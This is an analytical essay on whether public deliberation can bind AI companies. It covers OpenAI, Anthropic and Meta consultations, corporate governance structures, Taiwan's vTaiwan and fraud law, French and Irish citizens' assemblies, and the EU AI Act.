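OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports findings from ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries. One team, Collective Dialogues, developed guidelines with American participants on subjects including vaccine information, and every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The team also always found a small group who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Several teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some noticed that people recruited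 online were more optimistic about AI.

Changeable opinion is a problem for moving a process to L3, because a binding result could be out of date within months. Participants seem to have recognized this, since a clause asking for regular policy updates won 85% support on average.

OpenAI then announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the grant programme, writes in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. No company decision depended on the ten teams' answers, so the grants stayed at L0, though they prepared the ground for an L1 process.

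### OpenAI's Model Spec

In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned that it had run pilot studies with around 1,000 people on its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports on a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts with four possible answers each, ranked the answers and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

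The 80% figure compares people's rankings with an AI model's reading of a document that OpenAI calls underspecified. OpenAI had trained that model on data about human preferences, which could bring its rankings closer to people's than the text alone would. OpenAI also chose the prompts and wrote or generated the answers.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, drafting some by hand and using a reasoning model to draft others. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. The accepted changes include new wording on political content, described in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored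 to particular audiences, and a news summary by LLMBase agrees on both.

OpenAI had substantive reasons for its refusal. The reviewers worried that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, a risk that people can't see when ranking four answers to one prompt. Participants had also judged erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety or emotional dependence. A longer process with expert evidence might have led them to the same conclusion, but OpenAI did not ask them to review the final proposals, so we don't know whether they would have agreed. The exercise is at L1. OpenAI could have reached L2 with the same participants and the same review if it had published its grounds for refusing proposals before consulting them and adopted all other proposals by default.

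OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment as a form of public feedback.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans through Polis. It trained a research model on the public's list and compared it with one trained on a list written by its staff. According to Landemore, the public model's output was less biased in some areas. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which dates Anthropic's announcement to 17 October 2023, describes the public model's performance as equal or even better, and presents the experiment as the beginnings of a more democratic way to train AI.

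That result weakens the common objection that public input makes a product worse. But the test was mild, because the public's list contained principles that most groups could accept, and none required Anthropic to give up a source of income.

Ovadya and colleagues report that in 2024 Anthropic added one clause from the exercise, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to the constitution used to train Claude 3, a deployed model. They place the exercise between L0 and L1. They think it could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how to merge, edit and reject the public's principles, and as L3 if Anthropic had committed to adopting them.

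Anthropic published its next big revision, a new constitution, in January 2026. According to Landemore, this one was instead written by a small internal team with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on decentralised technology, finds clear evidence that the big AI companies have explored democratic governance of their models but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted it.

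### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has run public deliberations, called Community Forums, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. They use deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject in small groups with briefing material and experts, then answers the survey again. According to Landemore, a 2022 forum brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries together online to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

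Two forums on generative AI followed. The earlier one asked "What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users?" *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, compares the views of 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after the discussion. Majorities thought a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations and could seem human-like, provided that users knew.

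The next forum's questions rested on more assumptions. One of them, listed in Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Participants could discuss how an agent should volunteer help, but the question presupposes that it should.

In November 2025 Meta ran a forum with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that 503 people from India and the United States took part. Participants supported AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance, though less so if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred telling it about their culture to having it guess from their location or language.

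Meta's account of the joint forum mentions no product or rule that any of the six companies changed as a result. In a statement published by Stanford FSI, Meta vice-president Rob Sherman said that technology serves people better when it draws on their feedback. Ovadya and colleagues rate Meta's forums on AI at L1 because they only inform decisions. The joint forum was an unusual missed opportunity, because six companies had put the same questions to the same people. A joint promise to require final approval for medical and financial tasks would have burdened each company less than a promise made alone.

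### Consultations in 2026

No AI company appears to have run a large deliberation about its own policies in 2026. The closest equivalent is a survey published by Anthropic (2026), for which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Some 71% wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety.

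In response, Anthropic pointed to its own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most capable models and government authority to block or recall dangerous ones. It also plans to repeat the survey. The survey is L1 at most on the scale, because it measured opinion and gave respondents nothing to decide. Its results are a problem for company consultations in general, because most respondents did not want the company to be the one deciding. The low figure for government is also a problem for those who would leave the matter to regulators.

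Researchers are also working on ways to consult far more people at once. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, mostly by Google DeepMind staff, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. A separate model drafts the policy after each round. The 746 participants each tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities: speaking for themselves in a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone.

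Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and speaking in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The research did not commit Google to anything.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, an AI agent moved the final budget closer to what its simulated client wanted if the client told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also did better. People who know how to instruct an AI system would therefore get more say. In an earlier trial, agents drafted written rules for controlling swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Anthis and colleagues then switched to budgets to force real trade-offs. If people behave like their simulated stand-ins, which is far from certain, many of the high approval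 figures for written principles in company consultations may reflect how little the principles required anyone to give up.

Landemore wants the companies to go much further. She proposes a global consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, each of which reaches about a billion people a month, followed by live online deliberation and then by citizens' assemblies that could replace the earlier results. She admits that models run by a few companies would make poor neutral secretaries, and that the resulting charter would bind only as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, through reputation and repeated citation. Those who refused to join could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. But the companies and states with the most chips would have to impose that penalty, and the charter is meant to restrain them. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*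 (Landemore, 2026), published a month later, calls for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The companies would then no longer choose the question, but they would still have to be persuaded or forced to follow the answer.

### Facebook's votes

Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) noted in *Participatory AI* that the early company-led experiments only inform decisions. Yet Facebook (now Meta) had offered its users a much stronger role in 2009, after a dispute over its terms of service. It would hold a vote of all users on any proposed rule change that attracted more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

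On paper this was close to L4, since an event outside the company's control could trigger a binding decision. In practice the threshold was too high to reach. About 665,000 people voted in 2009, and most of them supported Facebook's proposal. In June 2012 about 343,000 voted and 87% opposed the changes, but Facebook adopted them. In December 2012 the company proposed, among other changes, to abolish the votes. About 669,000 people voted and some 88% rejected the changes. Facebook had just over a billion users, so a binding result needed roughly 300 million votes. Turnout was under 0.1%, and the company went ahead with the changes.

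Few people will vote on the wording of a privacy policy, and a tiny, self-selected turnout is a weak mandate. Facebook's defenders could fairly say that 589,000 objectors shouldn't decide for a billion people. A random sample solves that problem, since 1,500 well-chosen people can represent the rest. Meta's later forums used random samples, but the company didn't promise to follow their decisions. Facebook's earlier voting system also let the company propose ending the system under its existing rules, which meant that low turnout worked in the company's favour.

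### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, has proved more durable. Its panel of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, so it can't cut off the money at short notice. Meta has promised to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

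Ovadya and colleagues rate the board's decisions on posts L4 and its policy advice L1, and add that the board was not designed to represent the public. A 2023 case from Cambodia involved both a decision and advice. The board ruled on a video in which the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta complied with the board's order to take the video down but declined its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

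In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and its Oversight Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. Meta had given the board the power to decide on individual posts, each worth almost nothing to the company, but kept the power to write the rules. The compliance condition from the previous section predicts this, because Meta loses so little by obeying any one decision that even a modest loss of reputation from disobeying would be worse.

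### Trustees, charities and attorneys general

A company can also bind itself through its ownership structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and the share of the board they can elect increased in stages to a majority. Directors chosen this way are meant to give weight to the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, when it conflicts with profit.

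Anthropic's trustees answer to the trust's purpose and to one another. They choose their own successors, and no public process appoints or removes them. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the design, wrote in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Users, staff and people harmed by a model have no such right. Anthropic also announced that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentage. It called the trust an experiment, and this provision allows for changes if the experiment goes wrong. However, the provision also lets a sufficiently united group of investors remove a restraint meant to protect the public from investors.

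A charity has controlled OpenAI since the company created a for-profit arm in 2019, and state attorneys general can take a charity to court if it abandons its purpose. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would have given up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated, and a coalition of nonprofits and former employees urged them to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said the charity would stay in charge.

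OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 on terms agreed with both attorneys general. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

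The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut $10 billion from its planned investment if the restructuring had not been completed by the end of 2025, so the company had far more to lose than the two officials if they withheld approval. Both are elected, which gives the public an indirect hold over OpenAI that it lacks over Anthropic's trust. That hold is weaker now that the deal has closed, because the officials would have to go to court to enforce the terms. They would also have to find out about a breach, and at the outset the foundation's board and the company's had nearly the same members. Even a board that is independent on paper can lose to investors and employees, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when staff threatened to leave.

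### A pledge the company could rewrite

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which the company could edit. Anthropic pledged not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability until it had matching safeguards, and to pause if necessary. The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

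Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and regular Risk Reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the world might be less safe. The company had hoped its example would lead to industry-wide rules, but governments had moved slowly and the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, so it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. And a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards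 alone, particularly those against theft by states.

The argument about the least careful developer may well be right, and a promise that no longer reflects what a company will do misleads people who rely on it. But the old pledge was most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and the new policy exempts that situation. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing. Anthropic also knew about competition when it made the promise, although the race has since become faster and far more expensive.

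Anthropic could change its pledge without any outsider's agreement. It could have given the trustees of its independent Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any weakening of the pledge, but its policy required the board only to consult them. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also lacks an outside check, because nobody can enforce it in court.

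## When has public deliberation produced rules that powerful companies had to obey?

Every promise in the previous section came from the company that would have to keep it. A government can instead ask the public what a company should have to do, then write the answer into law. Advocates of deliberation tools most often cite Taiwan as an example of this working. Uber, Meta and Google have all faced rules there that followed public deliberation, though the deliberation may not have caused the rules.

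### The promise behind vTaiwan

In spring 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days to stop a trade deal with China. That December, cabinet minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon run by g0v, a community of programmers who build tools for open government. She asked the volunteers for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, and they built vTaiwan.

An admiring article from 2016, also called *vTaiwan*, describes four stages. Polis collects and groups opinions, officials and scholars respond to them at a broadcast meeting, and the people most affected then meet in person. Finally, the government either adopts the points of consensus or explains, point by point, why it can't yet do so. This last stage is a duty to respond, meaning that an authority must adopt a recommendation or publicly explain its refusal.

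According to the article, Tsai offered the volunteers "binding consultation". The phrase overstates the promise, because a government can explain itself and still refuse. The promise was still more than OpenAI or Meta gave the people they consulted, and it comes close to L2 on the Democracy Levels. Tsai could speak only for the cabinet, which drafts bills and issues regulations, and not for the parliament, which passes laws. Puja Ohlhaver was therefore probably right to doubt that Taiwan's parliament had agreed in advance to abide by the results.

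### Uber

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013. Its uberX service let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars, and the transport ministry treated this as illegal. vTaiwan ran a Polis conversation about uberX from 17 July to 15 August 2015.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. In *Sorting a Public*, Moats and Tseng use the platform's daily data to count 1,737 participants, who cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung puts the number above 4,500 in *The Join platform & vTaiwan*. The software divided voters into two groups, broadly for and against Uber. Moats and Tseng think this forced split hid more nuanced positions, which they found when they read the comments in order.

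Uber published its own analysis of the votes, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*. These were some of the points with wide support:

- Private drivers who carry passengers should have passenger liability insurance (92% of 555 voters).
- The government should use the challenge from Uber to improve the regulation of taxis (95% of 233).
- The government should set fair rules for transport and not protect vested interests (86% of 429).

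People disagreed more about safety. Of those who had used Uber, 83% felt safe without a professionally licensed driver because the app records every trip, compared with 45% of those who hadn't. Uber concluded that the public wanted new regulations that would let it operate legally.

The stakeholders met on 27 August 2015 (transcript in archive.tw, 2015). The transport ministry argued that Uber set the prices, trained the drivers and assigned the trips, so it was a transport business, not just a website. Taxi drivers already had low incomes, and the cities had too many of them. Uber replied that private cars sit idle 80% of the time, and that setting up a legal rental fleet required NT$5 million in capital and ten new cars. Its lawyer indicated that professional driving licences would be a smaller obstacle than the rules on vehicles. The taxi companies complained that they had to charge by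 the meter while Uber raised its prices at busy times.

One participant kept asking which insurer provided the NT$20 million of cover that Uber advertised, but Uber's representatives hadn't brought the policy. Tsai closed the meeting by asking Uber to disclose its Taiwanese income so that officials could audit its taxes, and to say whether it was liable in disputes between passengers and drivers.

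According to the news site Shareable, Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, and to review its insurance with the transport minister. Taiwan Taxi, a large fleet, offered better service in return for the right to vary its prices with demand. On 23 May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. High-end taxis booked through an app could operate if they did not undercut metered fares. Apps would have to identify the driver and car and show an estimated fare and customer ratings, and operators would report each ride for tax.

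The government had adopted the points, as it had agreed to, but Uber had not kept its own promises. Tang, who had helped to moderate the meeting, told an audience that UberX "did not yet meet these promises". The maximum fine for an illegal trip was NT$150,000 (about $4,700), and Uber kept operating.

In December 2016 the legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million (about $780,000) in an amendment aimed at Uber, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). The new fines applied from 6 January 2017. The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan wrote in *Uber Runs Out of Gas in Taiwan* (2017) that the authorities fined Uber more than NT$1 billion in just under a month. NT$1 billion equals 40 fines at the new maximum, or more than 6,600 at the old one. Uber suspended its service on 10 February.

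In the compliance condition described earlier, the cost of obeying had hardly changed since 2015, but the sanction was about 167 times larger. Uber returned in April 2017 in partnership with licensed rental companies. Those companies set the fares, and only professional drivers could take trips, according to the chamber's follow-up, *Uber's on the Road Again* (2017).

In December 2018 the Taipei High Administrative Court revoked some of the fines, those imposed on Uber and 223 drivers between September 2014 and February 2017, according to Auto Rental News' *Uber Allowed to Resume Operations in Taiwan* (2018). By then Uber had been using its new business model for 20 months.

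The transport ministry then decided that the rental model was also too much like a taxi service. Its 2019 "Uber clause" would require rental services to charge by the hour or day and return cars to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei that April, and an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019) said that the clause's unstated purpose was to protect the established taxi fleets. A ministry official told the newspaper that Uber had to become either a rental company or a taxi company. Uber later joined the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme, and said this was the second time it had changed its model under official guidance.

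Uber ended up operating roughly as the 2015 meeting had described, as a registered and insured service that does not undercut taxi meters, but the consultation does not deserve all the credit. Jason Lin, a legislator from the governing party, admitted to Fortune (2017) that taxi associations had lobbied heavily for a ban on Uber, so the legislature might have raised the fines without the Polis conversation. And people who voted against protecting vested interests may not have wanted the Uber clause. The deliberation's contribution is easier to see in the looser rules for taxis, which gave taxi companies something in exchange for new competition. Without the deliberation, Taiwan might have banned Uber's model and left the rest of the market as it was.

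### Online alcohol sales

Taiwan's Tobacco and Alcohol Administration Act bans shops from selling alcohol online because they can't check the buyer's age. Supporters and opponents of the ban had been deadlocked for six years when vTaiwan took up the question. According to the 2016 article, Polis broke the deadlock in three to five months.

The cabinet acted on the result on 28 April 2016, when it approved a draft amendment to allow online alcohol sales under strict conditions. Retailers would need approval from their local authority and would pay a registration fee, and the draft restricted where buyers could collect their orders, according to Yang (2016), in *Taiwan Regulations Loosened for Purchasing Alcohol Online*. The amendment still needed parliament's approval, and a new government took office three weeks later.

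Parliament did not pass the cabinet's draft. More than six years later, in August 2022, the ban on online alcohol sales was still in force, and the Taipei Times (2022) reported that three groups, including the Taiwan Alcoholism Prevention Association, were opposing another proposal to lift it. vTaiwan had produced an agreement among participants, but it couldn't stop opponents from taking their case to legislators later. The government lost nothing by delaying permission for the online shops to sell, whereas it had a reason to press on with Uber because it wanted the company to stop doing something.

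### Why vTaiwan lost ground

In July 2016 the new premier said that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan. That did not happen, and vTaiwan now deals mainly with digital policy. According to the Computational Democracy Project's page on *vTaiwan*, staff from the responsible agencies must take part in a consultation. But according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the government can refuse to put an issue on the platform at all, so it controls the agenda even if the process is open once it begins. The process also has several stages that take a lot of time and technical confidence, which favours educated participants. Tsai had also left office by July 2016, and her promise had been as much personal as institutional.

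Join, a government website where anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition, took over much of vTaiwan's role. If 5,000 people support a petition, the relevant agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 proposals (about 2%) had reached the threshold. A petition to allow the sale of menstrual cups gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. Join involves much less discussion than vTaiwan, but ministers cannot keep a qualifying petition off the agenda.

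### The 2024 assembly and the fraud law

By 2024, fraudulent advertisements on social media had become a serious political problem in Taiwan. Many used a faked image of a celebrity to sell investments. On 23 March that year, the digital ministry held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". The ministry describes the assembly in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*.

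The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers from the government's official short code. They received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate under 1%, and chose participants to match the population by age, gender and region. In a single afternoon, 447 people took part in 44 groups of about ten. Participants read a briefing booklet, put questions to eight experts and used Stanford University software that managed speaking time. The sample was far better educated than the population. Of the 436 people surveyed, 88% had at least a college degree.

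Support for tough measures was very high, but it fell during the discussion:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break integrity standards until the owner fixes them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should automatically detect and label AI-generated posts | 92.8% | 88.4% |
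| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The groups also asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines would be too low to matter compared with the profits from breaking the rules.

The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force about four months later, on 31 July 2024. The ministry applied the Act's advertising rules to Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which belong to four companies. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, explains the platforms' duties. A platform must verify who placed an advertisement and who paid for it, and publish both names. It must also label advertisements that contain a deepfake of a person, and produce a fraud prevention plan and an annual transparency report. A platform with no office in Taiwan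 must appoint a legal representative there. When the authorities notify a platform of a suspected fraud, it has 24 hours to remove or block the advertisement. If it misses that deadline, it may have to share liability for the victims' losses.

Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000), and the ministry can repeat them until the company complies. For serious or persistent violations, it can also slow a platform's traffic, disable its domain names or block access to it.

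In May 2025 the ministry issued its first penalty, fining Meta NT$500,000 for each of two Facebook advertisements that didn't name the advertiser and funder. The total of NT$1 million (about $34,000) is trivial for Meta. But if the platforms ran as many undisclosed advertisements in a week as the ministry's scanners found suspicious in the worst week of 2024, fines at that rate could total about NT$39 billion (about $1.3 billion). The four companies also filed their fraud prevention plans in 2025, the Taipei Times reported.

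#### Did the assembly produce the law?

In its report, the ministry claims only that the assembly's results "correspond to" a fraud bill that the cabinet had recently proposed. The cabinet approved that bill in May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly, and officials had almost certainly started drafting it before the assembly met. Taiwan had already changed its investment law in 2023 to make platforms remove fraudulent investment advertisements when notified and share liability for them. The ministry had been scanning for such advertisements since December 2023.

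Most of the assembly's questions were also about AI and false information in general, and the ministry's list of polled proposals doesn't include advertiser verification, which is central to the Act. Deepfake labelling is a much closer match. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said in interviews that participants suggested shared liability for losses and slowing the traffic of companies that ignored the rules. Both ideas appear in the Act, so if Tang's account is right, the assembly may have influenced the penalties.

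The assembly most likely accompanied a policy already under way and perhaps shaped parts of it. It also gave the government a good answer to companies that might call the law an attack on free expression. But an ordinary opinion poll would have served nearly as well, since about 90% of participants supported fines before any discussion.

#### Did the law reduce fraud?

The ministry says in *United Against Fraud* (2026) that high-risk financial and investment advertisements fell from a peak of 77,484 a week in 2024 to an average of about 388 a week in June 2026. Impersonation advertisements fell from 38,139 a week to about 670. The ministry produced these figures by scanning advertising platforms for patterns typical of fraud.

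Even if the scans are accurate, comparing a single worst week with a monthly average makes the fall look steeper. The scans would also miss fraudsters who change their wording or move to private chat groups. Other measures started at about the same time. The ministry opened a public reporting website in September 2024, which by July 2026 had received 1.1 million reports, 542,082 of them confirmed as fraudulent. Platforms may also have tightened their checks on advertisers for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. The ministry doesn't say in which month of 2024 the peak came, so it's unclear how much of the fall happened before the duty to verify advertisers took effect in January 2025.

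Changes in the counting are unlikely to explain all of a 99% fall, and the law probably helped a good deal. The figures don't include the money victims lost, which would be a better test.

### A president's promise in France

President Emmanuel Macron created the Citizens' Convention on Climate after the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people drawn by lot developed proposals, in a spirit of social justice, for cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations.

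France's Citizens' Convention for Climate made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends, and accepted the other 146 in principle. Ministries and parliament then weakened many of them. For example, the convention wanted a tax on new cars over 1,400 kilograms, but the government set the threshold at 1,800. Macron also announced a referendum on putting climate protection into the constitution, but dropped it in 2021 because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording.

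The environmental news site Reporterre calculated in 2021 that the government had adopted only about 10% of the convention's proposals as written. The government claimed to have adopted most of them, but it counted partial adoptions. When the convention's members reconvened in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

The process did produce a binding rule for airlines. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. Parliament set the limit at two and a half hours in the climate law of August 2021, and the ban, which took effect in 2023, covered just three routes from Paris-Orly. Air France had already given up those routes in 2020 as a condition of €7 billion in state-backed loans. The loans therefore affected Air France more than the convention did, although the law stopped its rivals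 from taking over the routes.

Macron's promise had no legal force. The members could complain, and their complaints embarrassed him, but they couldn't take him to court.

### Referendums in Ireland

Irish assemblies have a more reliable route to a decision because only a referendum can change the constitution. If the government accepts an assembly's recommendation for an amendment and parliament approves a wording, voters decide and the result is binding.

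In 2013 an Irish constitutional convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in May 2018.

But a well-run assembly doesn't guarantee a public majority. On the day voters approved same-sex marriage, they also rejected, by 73% to 27%, a lower minimum age for presidents, which the same convention had supported. In March 2024 the government held referendums on two amendments that had grown out of an assembly on gender equality. One would have widened the constitution's definition of the family, and 68% voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage on women's duties in the home with one on care within families, and 74% voted against it.

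The assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government changed this to say that the state would "strive" to support it. Some carers and disability campaigners opposed the amendment for that reason, and other voters found the new language on families too vague. We can't know whether the assembly's version would have passed. Between 2015 and 2024, six referendums followed Irish deliberations, counting the 2018 vote to remove the offence of blasphemy, and voters approved three.

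These votes show that a public process can bind a government and that the final authority can overrule the sample, but none of them was about a company.

### A duty to respond in East Belgium

In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community, which has fewer than 80,000 people, created a permanent system of citizens' assemblies by law. A council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from people who have served on earlier assemblies, chooses the topics. Separate assemblies of 25 to 50 people then work on those topics, which have included care, inclusive schooling and housing.

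Members of parliament and ministers must discuss each set of recommendations with the assembly in public, say whether and how they will carry them out, and give reasons if they refuse. About a year later they meet again to review progress. This avoids two weaknesses of vTaiwan, because politicians don't control the agenda and the duty to respond doesn't depend on one minister. But a parliament could comply in full and still reject every recommendation. The community's parliament also has no power over company law, which belongs to the Belgian federal state.

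### How often do authorities follow the advice?

The OECD's 2020 report on the "deliberative wave" is the best source of general figures on implementation, though it had data for only 55 processes, fewer than one in five of those it collected. Public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 42 of the 55 (76%), all of them in 20 (36%) and none in six (11%).

These figures are encouraging, but the 55 cases are probably not typical. Authorities are more likely to keep and publish a record when they have followed the advice. Counting recommendations also gives a new cycle path the same weight as a new tax. A French ministry could soften a proposal and still call it adopted. Most of the processes were local and dealt with matters such as planning, where the authority already had the power and money to act. Authorities that agreed to hold a process were usually open to at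 least some of what it recommended.

### What the successes had in common

The time from the start of deliberation to a binding result varied a great deal:

| Process | Hook | Time to a binding result |
|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber | Adopt or explain, later backed by heavy fines | 19 months until Uber suspended its service |
| vTaiwan on alcohol | Adopt or explain | No law more than six years after the cabinet's draft |
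| Taiwan's 2024 assembly | None, but a bill was already on its way | 4 months to the law, 14 to the first fine |
| French climate convention | President's promise | 22 months to a weakened law |
| Irish assembly on abortion | Referendum | 19 months |
| Irish assembly on gender equality | Referendum | 50 months, then defeat |

In the two cases where large companies clearly had to give way, a state had authority over something they needed. Uber needed its drivers to be allowed to work on Taiwanese roads, and the advertising platforms needed access to Taiwanese users. Each company could have left, but it would have lost the whole market. Under both laws, the authorities could also fine each trip or advertisement separately, so the penalties could grow with the size of the business.

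Officials' advance commitments mattered less than advocates suggest. Tsai's promise got consensus points into regulations within a year, but it had no effect on the rules for online alcohol sales once the decision passed to parliament. Macron's promise was broader but produced less. Commitments seem to work best when the person who makes them also controls the next step, or when a law or constitution specifies that step.

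Taiwan's two successes also had strong domestic support that did not come from the deliberation. Taxi associations wanted tougher rules for Uber. Telecom and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, so few politicians would have defended the platforms. The alcohol proposal had organised opponents and no comparable group of voters pushing for it.

The companies that lost were all foreign. Taiwan did not depend on Uber or Meta for much tax revenue or many jobs, and no large Taiwanese company stood to lose from the rules. A government would find it much harder to impose a similar rule on its own country's most valuable AI companies if it saw them as a source of national power.

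## Could AI laws and licences give public decisions force?

Taiwan could make Meta and Google obey because it controlled their access to Taiwanese users. The European Union similarly controls frontier AI developers' access to a market of about 450 million people, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce rules written for those developers. American states have also passed laws, with much smaller penalties. Elected legislators wrote all these rules, but the public has almost no formal role in deciding how regulators use them.

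### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every company that provides a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, which includes biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

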